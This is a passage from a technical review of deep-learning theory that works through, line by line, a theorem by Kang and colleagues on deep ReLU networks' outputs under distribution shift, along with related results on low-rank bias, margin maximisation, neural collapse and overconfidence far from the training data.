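The proof constructs a deep network and compares it with the optimum. The first $k$ layers copy the shallow network, with every weight multiplied by $\alpha=B^{-(k'-k)/k'}$. The shallow network has one output, which is never negative on the training data, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Each of the remaining $k'-k$ layers is a single neuron that multiplies this output by $\beta=B^{k/k'}$. Since $\alpha^k\beta^{k'-k}=1$, the deep network gives the same output as the shallow one on the training data. No layer has a Frobenius norm above $B^{k/k'}$.

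The optimum's weights cannot be larger in total than those of this hand-built network. Its layers also have equal Frobenius norms, because otherwise scaling one layer down and another up by the same factor would reduce the total without changing the output. So each layer of the optimum has a Frobenius norm of at most $B^{k/k'}$. The product of the layers' spectral norms is the trivial bound on the output for an input of length 1, and this product is at least 1 here. The average spectral norm is therefore at least 1, and dividing by the common Frobenius norm gives the theorem.

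With a two-layer starting network and $B=5$, the bound on the harmonic mean is 1.17 for 20 layers and 1.03 for 100.

This result bounds an average over layers, so a few layers can still be far from rank one. With 100 layers, the inequality limits the sum of $1-1/r_i$ to 3.2. Three layers could then have very large norm ratios if nearly all the others had rank one. Adding depth does not rule out such exceptions, because the limit on the sum tends to $k\log B$, which is 3.2 here, as $k'$ grows. The theorem allows the first layer, which acts directly on the shifted input, to be one of them.

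### Why the classification bound stops at √2

For classification, Timor and colleagues take the smallest network whose training margins are all at least 1. Outputs are now negative for one of the classes, and a single ReLU neuron cannot pass those on. The construction therefore carries the number through a pair of neurons, using the identity

$$\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z.$$

One neuron holds the positive part and the other holds the negative part. Each extra layer is a multiple of the $2\times2$ identity matrix, and the last layer subtracts the second neuron from the first. The identity has a Frobenius norm $\sqrt2$ times its spectral norm, and this factor survives in the theorem. The harmonic mean of the norm ratios is at most

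$$\sqrt2\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt2}\right)^{k/k'}\sqrt{\frac{k'+1}{k'}},$$

which tends to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ as the depth grows. For the same two-layer network with $B=5$, it is 1.64 at 20 layers and 1.46 at 100.

A rank-one matrix could carry the signed number too. The matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ has rank one and sends the pair $(\sigma(z),\sigma(-z))$ to $(z,-z)$, which ReLU turns back into the original pair. But its Frobenius norm is 2, while the identity also preserves the pair and has norm $\sqrt2$, so minimising the norm favours the identity over this matrix. This does not prove that $r$ equals $\sqrt2$ at the optimum, since the theorem gives only an upper limit and some other arrangement might have a smaller ratio.

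The difference between 1 and $\sqrt2$ matters a lot for the split bound, because the factor $\sqrt{r^2-1}$ in its residual term rises from 0 to 1 between them. At $r=\sqrt2$ the bound is proportional to $|u\cdot x|+\|x_\perp\|$, which is never less than $\|x\|$, so with no further assumption about the residual the split bound is vacuous for every input. The average is also looser here, since a mean of $1/r_i$ equal to $1/\sqrt2$ would let 29% of the layers have very large norm ratios if the rest had rank one.

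### Stationary points and global optima

The classification theorem assumes that the weights $\theta$ solve the margin problem globally:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example.}$$

Gradient flow has been proved to reach only a weaker kind of solution. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the weights of a bias-free ReLU network converge in direction once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. Together with an earlier theorem of Lyu and Li, this means that the limit, suitably rescaled, is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, like a point of zero gradient in an unconstrained problem, but it need not be even a local minimum.

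Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, examine when gradient flow reaches an optimum of the margin-maximisation problem rather than only a KKT point. It reaches the global optimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth, but may not reach even a local optimum in two-layer ReLU networks. For the ReLU case, they construct a training set on which gradient flow, from a random start, has a positive probability of converging to a KKT point that small changes to the weights would improve.

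For example, let the inputs be $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$, and let the network have two hidden neurons, initially pointing along $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The downward neuron is inactive on both inputs, so its weights never change, and their share of the total squared weights tends to zero. The upward neuron fits both examples alone and grows without limit along $(0,1)$. After rescaling to a smallest margin of 1, the squared weights sum to 8. Two neurons, each pointing at a different input, would achieve the same margin with a sum of only 3.88. Turning the inactive neuron slightly towards either input, with a small positive output weight, lowers the sum, so the limit is not a local optimum.

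In this example, the inferior solution has a first layer of exactly rank one, while the global optimum has $r=1.03$. A solution that misses the global optimum therefore does not necessarily have a higher rank, but Timor and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it and so does not limit its norm ratios.

Vardi and colleagues show that in two-layer networks without shared weights, if every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example, the KKT point is a local optimum, though perhaps not a global one. For deeper networks they give counterexamples even under this condition, at least when some connections may be missing. The low-rank theorem needs many layers, so it relies on global optimality where there is the least reason to expect it. The regression version has a similar gap because, as Timor and colleagues note, nobody has shown that gradient flow on the squared loss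 favours solutions with small weights. Weight decay pushes towards such solutions, but that does not prove that training finds the one with the smallest weights.

### Following the path of training from a small start

Other proofs describe how the weights change during training. If all weights start close to zero, training begins near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. The weights stay near this point for a while, then leave along an escape direction, in which they grow while their proportions stay fixed. Bantzis and colleagues analyse the fastest escape direction for deep ReLU networks.

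In that direction the deeper layers are approximately rank one. For layer $\ell$, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest, which equals $1-1/r^2$, is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt\ell-c}\qquad\text{for }\ell>c^2,\qquad\text{with } c=\rho\sqrt{2\log\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the product of the Frobenius norms of the input data and the loss gradient at zero output, divided by the escape speed. A share cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous until $\ell$ passes $81c^2$, which for $\rho=2$ happens at layer 450.

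One step of the proof is more useful at realistic depths. It shows that for any fraction $p$, at least $(1-p)L$ of the $L$ layers have activations whose share outside the top direction is at most $2\log\rho/(pL)$. With $\rho=2$ and 20 layers, at least ten layers have a share below 14%. This step does not identify which layers these are, but a separate argument shows that once one layer's activations are close to rank one, those of all later layers must be too, which is why the result applies mainly to deeper layers.

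Early layers can be far from rank one. Bantzis and colleagues place eight points evenly on a circle, with loss gradients of alternating sign, and use a three-layer network. The fastest escape direction with only rank-one matrices has a speed of 0.414, but a direction whose first layer has rank two reaches 0.5. That first layer has two equal singular values, so $r=\sqrt2$ again. In their experiments, projected gradient descent, which holds the total size of the weights fixed, found the faster direction, and did so more often in wider networks. If the speed stayed at 0.5 in deeper networks, $\rho$ would be 16 for these data, and the general bound would not constrain any layer before about layer 115,000.

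They also trained a six-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. After the first escape, each layer had a single dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six, so the low-rank structure appears far sooner than the bound requires. A second large singular value emerged towards the end of training. The theorem covers only the fastest direction of the first escape. The paper conjectures that wide networks find this direction and that their layers stay near rank one until the next saddle.

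Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, follow the whole course of training in a simpler setting. They study two-layer networks with one output, trained on the squared loss with orthogonal inputs, in the limit as the initial weights shrink to zero. Training moves from one saddle point to the next, and each move activates one more neuron and raises the rank by one. Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels have its sign, so after roughly $\log n$ moves the network has fitted nearly all $n$ examples. The final rank therefore grows slowly with the amount of data.

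With bounded labels, the resulting squared weights sum to at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt n$, the same order as the smallest possible sum. The solution with the smallest sum uses two neurons, one for the positive labels and one for the negative. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow reaches this solution only when the width is of order $2^n$, or about $10^{30}$ neurons for 100 examples. The networks in this theorem need a width of order $\log n$ to fit the data.

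Their formulas for the final weights can be used to estimate $r$. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ in equal numbers and each new neuron fits exactly half of what remains for its sign. The hidden weight vectors are perpendicular, and within each sign their squared lengths shrink by a factor of $\sqrt2$ from one neuron to the next. For large $n$, this gives $r\approx2.6$, compared with $\sqrt2$ for the smallest solution. The total of the squared weights is only 2.4 times the minimum. So a network can have total squared weights within a small factor of the minimum and still have a norm ratio well above the optimal one. This makes it harder to treat the exact optimum in Timor and colleagues' theorem as a minor assumption.

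Weaker guarantees exist for two-layer networks. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) cites proofs that the first layer of a ReLU or leaky ReLU network has a bounded stable rank, $r^2$, when training converges. A bounded $r$ can still be too large for the split bound. The paper itself shows that, with smooth activations, each step of gradient descent changes the first layer mostly within a low-dimensional subspace. This result concerns only the change in the weights, so $r$ can stay high if the initial weights are large and random.

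### More than two classes

All the rank-one results above apply only to networks with a single output or to an early stage of training. A classifier with $K$ classes has $K$ outputs, and researchers disagree about which higher rank is optimal for it. One candidate is deep neural collapse, a pattern that experiments have often found in the last layers of trained classifiers. In this pattern, all training examples of a class have the same internal features, and in a bias-free network the average features of different classes are perpendicular and equally long. Each weight matrix then has to map $K$ perpendicular vectors to $K$ others, which gives it $K$ equal singular values and $r=\sqrt K$, or about 3.16 for ten classes.

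Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, prove that neural collapse is usually not optimal. They use a simplified model of the last $L$ layers, in which the features entering those layers are free variables and every matrix has weight decay. Collapse is usually not optimal because greater depth makes weight decay favour matrices with few non-zero singular values. If $L$ linear layers multiply to give a matrix with singular values $s_i$, the smallest possible total of their squared weights is proportional to $\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$. With $L=2$, this sum is 8 for either one singular value of 8 or two of 4. With $L=20$, it is 1.23 for the single value and 2.30 for the pair, because $s^{2/L}$ is close to 1 for any moderate $s$ and the sum is therefore close to the number of non-zero singular values.

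They then construct a solution whose intermediate matrices have a rank of order $\sqrt K$ and which has a lower loss than collapse. This holds for at least six classes with four or more layers, or at least ten classes with three layers. With ten classes, the rank falls from ten to five. The weight matrices in the middle of the construction have five equal singular values, so $r$ is 2.24 there. ReLU restores the full rank just before the output layer, so the network can still separate all ten classes.

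With two classes, collapse is optimal in this model, and the collapsed solution's matrices have $r=\sqrt2$. This is also the limit of Timor and colleagues' classification bound, even though the model uses two outputs and the squared loss, so the $\sqrt2$ is probably not just an artefact of their construction.

In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extend the result to cross-entropy loss and prove that the number of non-negligible singular values at a global minimum stays below a fixed limit as the depth increases. Collapse is not optimal, but they argue that experiments keep finding it because collapsed solutions are more common in the loss landscape than other critical configurations, so training is more likely to reach one.

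Súkeník and colleagues likewise attribute collapse to the optimisation procedure. Their experiments produced low-rank solutions when weight decay was strong, the learning rate high and the network narrow. Weaker decay, a lower learning rate or a wider network led to higher rank, and often to collapse itself. Overparameterised networks are usually wide, which made low rank less likely in these experiments. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) lists several other theoretical papers that link low rank to weight decay.

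## A theorem for deep ReLU networks, and whether it beats the trivial bound

Kang and colleagues bound a deep ReLU network's output on shifted inputs by combining the split into a dominant direction and a residual with the low-rank theorem of Timor and colleagues. As printed, the bound is always larger than the trivial one, because one inequality in the proof is needlessly loose. Without that inequality, the bound can be smaller than the trivial one at any layer close enough to rank one. But only the last layer is certain to be that close, and for that layer the theorem's conclusion is already one of its assumptions.

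These criticisms come from checking the proof line by line, not from a published critique. The preprint and the conference version have the same theorem and proof, and the conference's record of the paper shows no erratum. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, a 2023 workshop paper by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, had already reported that predictions tend towards a constant on shifted inputs.

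### The setting, and the size of features in training

The network has $L$ layers of width $m$, no biases and a single output. It is trained by gradient flow on the exponential loss, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The paper's general set-up allows inputs of any bounded length, but the low-rank step requires inputs of length at most 1.

The theorem sets the smallest training margin, $\gamma$, to 1. At this scale each matrix has spectral norm at most $C_0^{1/L}$, so the product of the $L$ norms is at most $C_0$. $C_0$ is therefore the trivial bound for every input in the unit ball. $C_0$ is at least 1 because a training input in the ball reaches margin 1.

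Let $h_j(x)$ be the vector that layer $j$ puts out after ReLU, with $h_0(x)=x$. These vectors are the network's internal features. Proposition 4.1 is a lower limit on their average length on new examples from the training distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}\|h_j(x)\| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{C_0}\left(\gamma-\tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{C_1\log m}{N\gamma}\right)\right).$$

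The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constant and logarithmic factors, and $C_1$ is a constant no smaller than $C_0^{3L/2}$.

The proof runs the trivial bound backwards. The layers after $j$ can stretch a vector by at most $C_0^{(L-j)/L}$, which is at most $C_0$, so an output of size $\gamma$ requires features of length at least $\gamma/C_0$. A generalisation bound then shows that most new examples have a margin of about $\gamma$, as the training examples do. (The lemma as printed limits the share of examples with large margins from above, while the proof needs a limit from below. Standard theorems provide one, at the cost of something like a factor of two in the margin.)

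The bound for the training examples needs no statistical argument. With $C_0=5$, 20 layers and margin 1, every training example has features of length at least $5^{-1/2}\approx0.45$ after layer 10.

For new examples, the proposition can require an enormous training set. If $C_0=2$ and $L=20$, then $C_1$ is at least $2^{30}$, about a billion. At width 100, the lower limit is then negative until $N$ passes 4.9 billion, even with the hidden constants set to 1. With $C_0=1.1$ and the same $L$ and width, the term that depends on $C_1$ and $N$ can fall below 1 with only about 80 examples. In the appendix, the proposition has $C_1^2$ in place of $C_1$ and the condition $C_1\ge C_0^L$, which raises the minimum value of this factor in the first example from about a billion to about a trillion. The result is plausible for real networks, but their accuracy on new examples is easy to measure, and those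 measurements are better evidence for the result than the proof is.

### The theorem and its condition on the shift

Theorem 4.1 starts from a shallower and narrower network that fits the training data with margin 1. It then considers a deeper and wider network trained on the same data by gradient flow. For the limit of this training, the theorem claims that each layer $j$ has a rank-one projection $A_j$, which keeps only the part of a vector along one direction. If some layer satisfies

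$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{OOD}}}\|A_jh_j(x)\| \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

then there is a constant $C_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{OOD}}}|f(x)| \;\lesssim\; C_0\left(\varepsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right).$$

The theorem's only assumption about the shift is the condition on $\varepsilon$, which restricts the features of the trained network, not the input distribution. Both the direction in $A_j$ and the features $h_j$ depend on the final weights, so nobody can check the condition before training, even with complete knowledge of the shifted distribution. Two networks trained on the same data from different initial weights can have different values of $\varepsilon$ for the same shift. The condition is closest to an assumption about the inputs when one applies the split to the first matrix, which acts directly on the inputs, but even then the direction depends on training.

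Kang and colleagues hypothesise, but do not prove, that shifted inputs meet the condition. They reason that training never optimises the network on such inputs. Their experiments are consistent with the hypothesis for many shifts but not for adversarial inputs.

A wide layer does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$. Random directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, but ReLU features are not, because none of their entries is negative. For example, if ReLU is applied to two independent vectors with standard Gaussian entries, the cosine of the angle between the results is close to $1/\pi$, or 0.32, in a wide layer and does not shrink as the width grows. If the dominant direction resembles a typical feature vector, an unrelated input would have about a third of its feature length along that direction.

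### The proof, step by step

The proof uses the known result that gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem, and assumes that this point is a global optimum.

The next step bounds the norm ratio $r_j=\|W_j\|_F/\|W_j\|$, using Timor and colleagues' comparison between the optimum and a shallow network with extra layers added. The paper writes each extra layer as a multiple of the $m\times m$ identity matrix, whose squared Frobenius norm is $m$, but uses 2 for that squared norm. Setting all but the first two diagonal entries to zero fixes this without changing the output. The comparison bounds an average over the layers, but the proof assumes the bound holds for every layer.

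The proof then splits one matrix $W_j$. Let $u_j$ be its dominant direction, and let $h=h_{j-1}(x)$ be the features that enter it. As in the two-layer proof, the residual part of the matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{r_j^2-1}\,\|W_j\|$, so

$$\|W_jh\|^2 \;\le\; \|W_j\|^2\Big((u_j\cdot h)^2+(r_j^2-1)\|h\|^2\Big).$$

The remaining layers need only the trivial bound. The layers before $j$ produce features of length at most $C_0^{(j-1)/L}$, and the layers after it stretch a vector by at most $C_0^{(L-j)/L}$. With the factor of $C_0^{1/L}$ from layer $j$, the powers multiply to $C_0$:

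$$|f(x)| \;\le\; C_0\sqrt{(u_j\cdot h)^2+r_j^2-1}.$$

This version corrects a few slips in the printed proof, none of which affects the basic idea. The paper approximates $W_j$ by a multiple of $u_ju_j^{\mathsf T}$, which assumes that the matrix sends its dominant direction back to itself, and a general rank-one matrix does not do this. The paper also puts the condition on $h_j$, the features leaving the layer, when it should be on the features entering it. Finally, an extra factor of $C_0^2$ appears next to the residual and later disappears.

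Another slip changes the numbers somewhat. The theorem assumes a bound on the mean of $|u_j\cdot h|$, but the proof uses a bound on its mean square. Suppose the component is 1 on a tenth of the shifted inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its root mean square is 0.32. With $r_j^2=1.03$, averaging the inequality above gives $0.26\,C_0$, whereas putting 0.1 in place of the root mean square gives $0.20\,C_0$. The simplest repair is to let $\varepsilon$ bound the root mean square, and then

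$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{OOD}}}|f(x)| \;\le\; C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+r_j^2-1}.$$

### Why the printed bound is weaker than the trivial one

The paper then drops the $-1$ from the residual factor $\sqrt{r_j^2-1}$ in this formula and replaces the resulting $r_j$ with an upper bound, which is the term $C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{(L+1)/L}$ in the theorem. Since $r_j$ is never below 1, the printed bound is at least $C_0(\varepsilon+1)$, while the trivial bound is $C_0$.

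Greater depth does not help. For a fixed $C_2$, the term tends to 1 as $L$ grows, so the printed bound tends to $C_0(\varepsilon+1)$.

The problem is also clear from the statement alone. The theorem only requires some constant $C_2$ to exist, so we can take $C_2=1$. The right-hand side is then $C_0(\varepsilon+\sqrt{1+1/L})$, which is larger than $C_0$, so the inequality follows from the trivial bound for every network with these spectral norms and every shifted distribution on the unit ball. It holds even for untrained networks and networks with no low-rank structure, and it does not need the condition on $\varepsilon$.

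Keeping the $-1$ changes this. The table gives both bounds as multiples of $C_0$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$. It assumes that the theorem's upper bound on $r_j$ is exact, which favours the theorem.

| $r_j^2$ | Printed bound, $\varepsilon+r_j$ | With the $-1$ kept, $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+r_j^2-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.03 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| 1.50 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.005 |

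The repaired bound is smaller than the trivial one whenever $r_j^2<2-\varepsilon^2$. At $r_j^2=2$ it is no better, for any $\varepsilon$.

As in the two-layer case, replacing $r_j^2-1$ by the squared ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest never makes the bound larger. Suppose a matrix has one dominant singular value and ten others that are each a tenth as large. Then $r_j^2=1.1$, and for $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound is $0.33\,C_0$ with the Frobenius norm and $0.14\,C_0$ with the second singular value. The low-rank theorem controls only $r_j$, so this version requires computing the singular values.

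### When the bound separates shifted inputs from training inputs

A bound can beat the trivial one without showing that outputs are smaller on shifted inputs than in training, which is the claim of interest. When the smallest training margin is 1, every training output has absolute value at least 1, so a bound on the mean output on shifted inputs must be below 1 to show any difference. The printed bound is always above 1, because $C_0$ and $r_j$ are both at least 1.

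The repaired bound is below 1 when

$$\varepsilon^2+r_j^2-1 \;<\; \frac{1}{C_0^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C_0=2$, this requires $r_j^2<1.24$. With $C_0=5$, it requires $r_j^2<1.03$, so the entry of 0.20 in the table is exactly on the borderline. With $C_0=20$, even a rank-one matrix fails the condition unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. $C_0$ is a product over all the layers, so it can easily be large in a deep network, which makes the condition very strict.

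A mean below 1 also allows exceptions. If the bound on the mean is 0.5, up to half of the shifted inputs could have outputs as large as the smallest training margin.

The same inequality gives information about the training examples. Each of them has an output of at least 1, so its component along $u_j$ must satisfy

$$(u_j\cdot h)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{C_0^2}-(r_j^2-1).$$

With $C_0=5$ and $r_j^2=1.02$, every training example has a component of at least 0.14, so a much smaller component distinguishes a shifted distribution from the training data. Once $r_j^2$ reaches 1.04, the right-hand side is no longer positive. The theorem then does not rule out a training example that has no component along the dominant direction and reaches margin 1 through the residual. In that case the direction does not distinguish the two distributions, and a small $\varepsilon$ is not evidence that the output is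 small.

### From an average over layers to every layer

The repaired bound requires one layer with both a small $r_j$ and a small $\varepsilon$. The low-rank theorem gives a lower limit on the average of $1/r_j$ over the layers. This guarantees only that at least one layer meets the limit, which the paper's lemma also states, so it does not justify the proof's claim that every layer does.

Unfortunately, the best layer may be the last one. The network has a single output, so $W_L$ is a single row, and a single row has rank one whatever the training data or the method of training. Its dominant direction is $u_L=W_L^{\mathsf T}/\|W_L\|$, so

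$$u_L\cdot h_{L-1}(x) \;=\; \frac{f(x)}{\|W_L\|}.$$

At this layer, assuming that the features have a small component along the dominant direction is the same as assuming that the output is small. The theorem is then correct, and its bound can be arbitrarily tight, but it only restates what it assumes.

The theorem is informative only if some layer before the last has $r_j$ near 1, and the lower bound on the average of $1/r_j$ does not guarantee such a layer. For example, if the matrices of a two-layer starting network have Frobenius norm at most 5 and the deep network has 20 layers, the theorem of Timor and colleagues requires the average of $1/r_j$ to be at least 0.61. The last layer has $1/r_j = 1$, so the average can meet this bound even if each of the other 19 layers has $r_j=1.70$. The residual factor $\sqrt{r_j^2-1}$ at those layers is then 1.37, and the repaired bound is vacuous at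 every layer except the last.

### The missing factor of √2

These figures include a factor of $\sqrt2$ that the paper's final statement of the lemma leaves out. It comes from the two neurons that carry a signed output past ReLU. Kang and colleagues correctly derive the corresponding factor of $1/\sqrt2$ in equation 7 of their appendix, but then absorb it into a constant raised to the power $1/L$. This doesn't work, because any fixed positive constant raised to that power tends to 1 as the depth $L$ grows. To absorb the factor, the constant would have to change exponentially with depth, by a factor of $2^{L/2}$.

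The size of the error is easy to calculate for a two-layer network whose matrices have Frobenius norm at most $B=5$. With 20 layers, the correct limit on the harmonic mean of the norm ratios is 1.64, but the constant defined in the proof gives 1.18. With 100 layers, the correct limit is 1.46 and the proof's constant gives 1.03. If every layer met the lower limit of 1.03, the residual factor at 100 layers would be 0.26, and the repaired bound would be well below the trivial one. With the correct limit, the factor is 1.06 and the bound is vacuous.

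Choosing a better shallow network cannot remove the problem, at least when the network has two layers and the training set includes both labels. Such a network has the form $\sum_k v_k\sigma(w_k\cdot x)$. If it gives a positive example in the unit ball a margin of 1, its neurons with positive output weights must satisfy $\sum|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\ge1$. The neurons with negative output weights must satisfy the same inequality for a negative example. Adding the two sums and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms is at least 2. So $B$ is at least $\sqrt2$, and for any such $B$ the correct limit is greater than $\sqrt2$ at every depth.

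The low-rank theorem therefore never guarantees a value of $r_j$ at which the repaired bound beats the trivial one in this setting. A trained layer may well have $r_j$ below $\sqrt2$ anyway, and one can check by computing $r_j$ from its weights. The repaired bound is valid with the computed value and doesn't need the theorem about training.

### The assumed global optimum

The low-rank lemma in the appendix applies only if gradient flow reaches a global optimum of the margin problem. Theorem 4.1 omits this condition and presents the result as a property of gradient flow. The proof cites the fact that every global optimum satisfies the KKT conditions, but it needs the converse, that every point satisfying the KKT conditions is a global optimum, which is false in general for ReLU networks.

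Vardi and colleagues also study a weaker property that extends to deep networks, which is whether a layer has the smallest possible weights that keep every margin at least 1 when all other layers are held fixed. For ReLU networks, the limit of gradient flow is a local optimum of this single-layer problem if every neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example, but otherwise it may not be even a local optimum. This result does not repair the low-rank lemma, because the lemma compares the trained network with one that differs in every layer at once.

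For deep linear networks the gap closes, because gradient flow does reach a global optimum. The limiting matrices in the proof by Vardi and colleagues have rank one, equal norms and aligned directions, so nothing is lost in the chain of inequalities and the repaired bound becomes an equality:

$$|f(x)| = C_0\,|u_1\cdot x|.$$

Here $u_1$ is the max-margin classifier of length 1, and $C_0$ is the reciprocal of its smallest training margin. If that margin is 0.2, then $C_0=5$, and a shifted input with a component of 0.1 along $u_1$ has an output of 0.5, half the smallest training margin of 1 after scaling by $C_0$. The condition on the shift involves a single direction in input space, which can be computed from the training data without training a network. The intuition behind the theorem is exactly right for linear networks, and all the difficulties above come from ReLU.

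### The bias in the final layer

A bias-free network's predictions can only shrink towards zero, so Kang and colleagues add a bias $b$ to the output to explain why predictions approach the optimal constant solution (OCS). Proposition 4.2 states that if the weights and bias of the network $f(x)+b$ converge in direction, the limiting bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, which are the training examples with the smallest value of $y f(x)$. They argue that the bias approximates the OCS if these labels occur in the same proportions as in the whole training set.

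The proposition gives only the sign of the bias, because $b$ is a single number and the constant of proportionality is unspecified. For the exponential loss with 90% positive examples, the OCS is $\tfrac12\log 9\approx1.10$. The learned bias has no fixed value to compare with this, because the paper notes that it keeps growing throughout training.

The derivation also has two problems. It uses the constraint $y f(x)\ge1-b$, but a margin of 1 for the full network requires $y f(x)\ge1-yb$. A positive bias makes negative examples harder to classify correctly, but in the printed constraint it lowers the threshold for both classes. The proof also assumes that all margin points have the same loss, which is false when they include both labels and $b$ is not zero.

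Suppose a training set has two inputs on a line, 0.9 with label $+1$ and 0.3 with label $-1$. Scaling the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so on positive numbers a network of any depth computes $f(x)=cx$ for some $c$. With an output bias $b$ added, margins of at least 1 require $0.9c+b\ge1$ and $-0.3c-b\ge1$, so $c\ge3.33$ and $b\le-2$. The classes are balanced, so the OCS is 0, but the bias is at least twice the smallest training margin in magnitude. As the input approaches zero, the output tends to $b$, a confident negative prediction.

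At $c=3.33$ and $b=-2$, $y f(x)$ is 3 for the positive example and $-1$ for the negative one. By the paper's definition, only the negative example is a margin point, so the label proportions differ from those of the training set. If the definition includes the bias, both examples are margin points and their labels sum to zero, which wrongly implies a bias of zero. This is wrong because the two examples contribute unequally to the bias. The weights are in balance only when the negative example's gradient is three times as strong, to make up for its smaller input.

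The underlying difficulty is that the weights and the final bias grow at different rates. Doubling the output of a 20-layer network takes only a 3.5% increase in each weight matrix, but the bias has to double. In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) prove that, for networks of this kind and under several assumptions, gradient flow tends to a KKT point of a margin problem that penalises only the parameters that must grow fastest. Here only the bias is penalised, so the problem is to minimise $\tfrac12b^2$ while keeping every margin at least 1. In the two-point example, the solution has $b=-2$. Proposition 4.2 instead starts from a problem that penalises all the weights but not the bias.

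The theorem of Kunin and colleagues assumes that the data cannot be separated without the penalised parameters. Theorem 4.1 assumes the opposite, that a bias-free network already fits the data, so the smallest possible penalty is zero, at $b=0$. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that in such cases gradient flow discards the unnecessary parameters where it can, which would make the bias negligible compared with the training margins. A negligible bias might still be close to the OCS, but neither case gives a reason to expect this.

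Their result also affects the low-rank step in practical networks, because that step relies on training to keep the total squared weights of all the layers small. In a fully connected network with biases, the margin problem may penalise only the last bias. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with normalisation layers, it penalises only the weights and bias of the last layer. In either case, comparing total weights does not constrain the earlier matrices. Explicit weight decay penalises them again, but training then minimises a different loss from the one in the theorem.

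## Proofs that outputs can grow away from the training data

Kang and colleagues' theorem covers only inputs of length at most 1 and requires weights with a dominant direction. Theorems without these conditions can reach the opposite conclusion. In some, the output or the confidence grows along a ray, and in another, a short step away from the training data reverses the predicted class. These results are consistent with the split bound, which allows large outputs for long inputs and for inputs that align with the residual weights.

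### Longer inputs in the same direction

The output of a bias-free ReLU network scales with its input, so for any $\alpha>0$

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x).$$

An output of 0.1 on an input of length 1 becomes 6.9 when the input is scaled to 69 times that length, and the probability of the predicted class rises from 52.5% to 99.9%. If half of these long inputs have the opposite label, the average logistic loss is about 3.5, five times the loss at zero output. No finite bound can hold along a whole ray from the origin unless the output is zero there.

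This scaling doesn't change the share of the input that lies along the dominant direction. For inputs of length $\rho$, the repaired bound from the previous section becomes $C_0\,\rho\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+r_j^2-1}$, where $\varepsilon$ now refers to the same inputs rescaled to length 1. With $C_0=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $r_j^2=1.03$, the bound is $0.4\rho$. It reaches the smallest training margin when the shifted inputs are 2.5 times as long as the longest inputs the theorem allows.

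Biases only delay the growth. Dividing the output on $\alpha x$ by $\alpha$ gives the output on $x$ of a network with the same weights and every bias divided by $\alpha$. These biases shrink as $\alpha$ grows, so far from the origin the network behaves like its bias-free version. If the signal grows by 0.1 per unit of length and the output bias is 2, the bias exceeds the signal only up to length 20, so any reversion to the OCS along such a ray is temporary.

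### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the softmax confidence of a multiclass ReLU classifier can tend to 1 as an input $x$ is scaled up. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with biases. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes an affine function $Vx+a$ on each. A ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it, so it crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one. In that region, the score of class $k$ on the input $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$, where $v_k$ is a row of $V$. As $\alpha$ grows, the lead of the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ over each other class grows linearly, so its softmax probability tends to 1. With ten classes, a lead of 9.1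 over each of the other nine gives a confidence of 99.9%.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no region has two identical rows in $V$. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition, but some ordinary networks violate it. In a fully connected network whose first layer has linearly independent weight vectors, some directions switch off every neuron in that layer, so the output is constant far out along those rays. These directions are a negligible share of the total unless the layer is tiny. With ten perpendicular weight vectors, they make up about one direction in a thousand, and each further neuron halves that share.

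Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not help, because scaling up the input by about the same factor makes the network equally overconfident.

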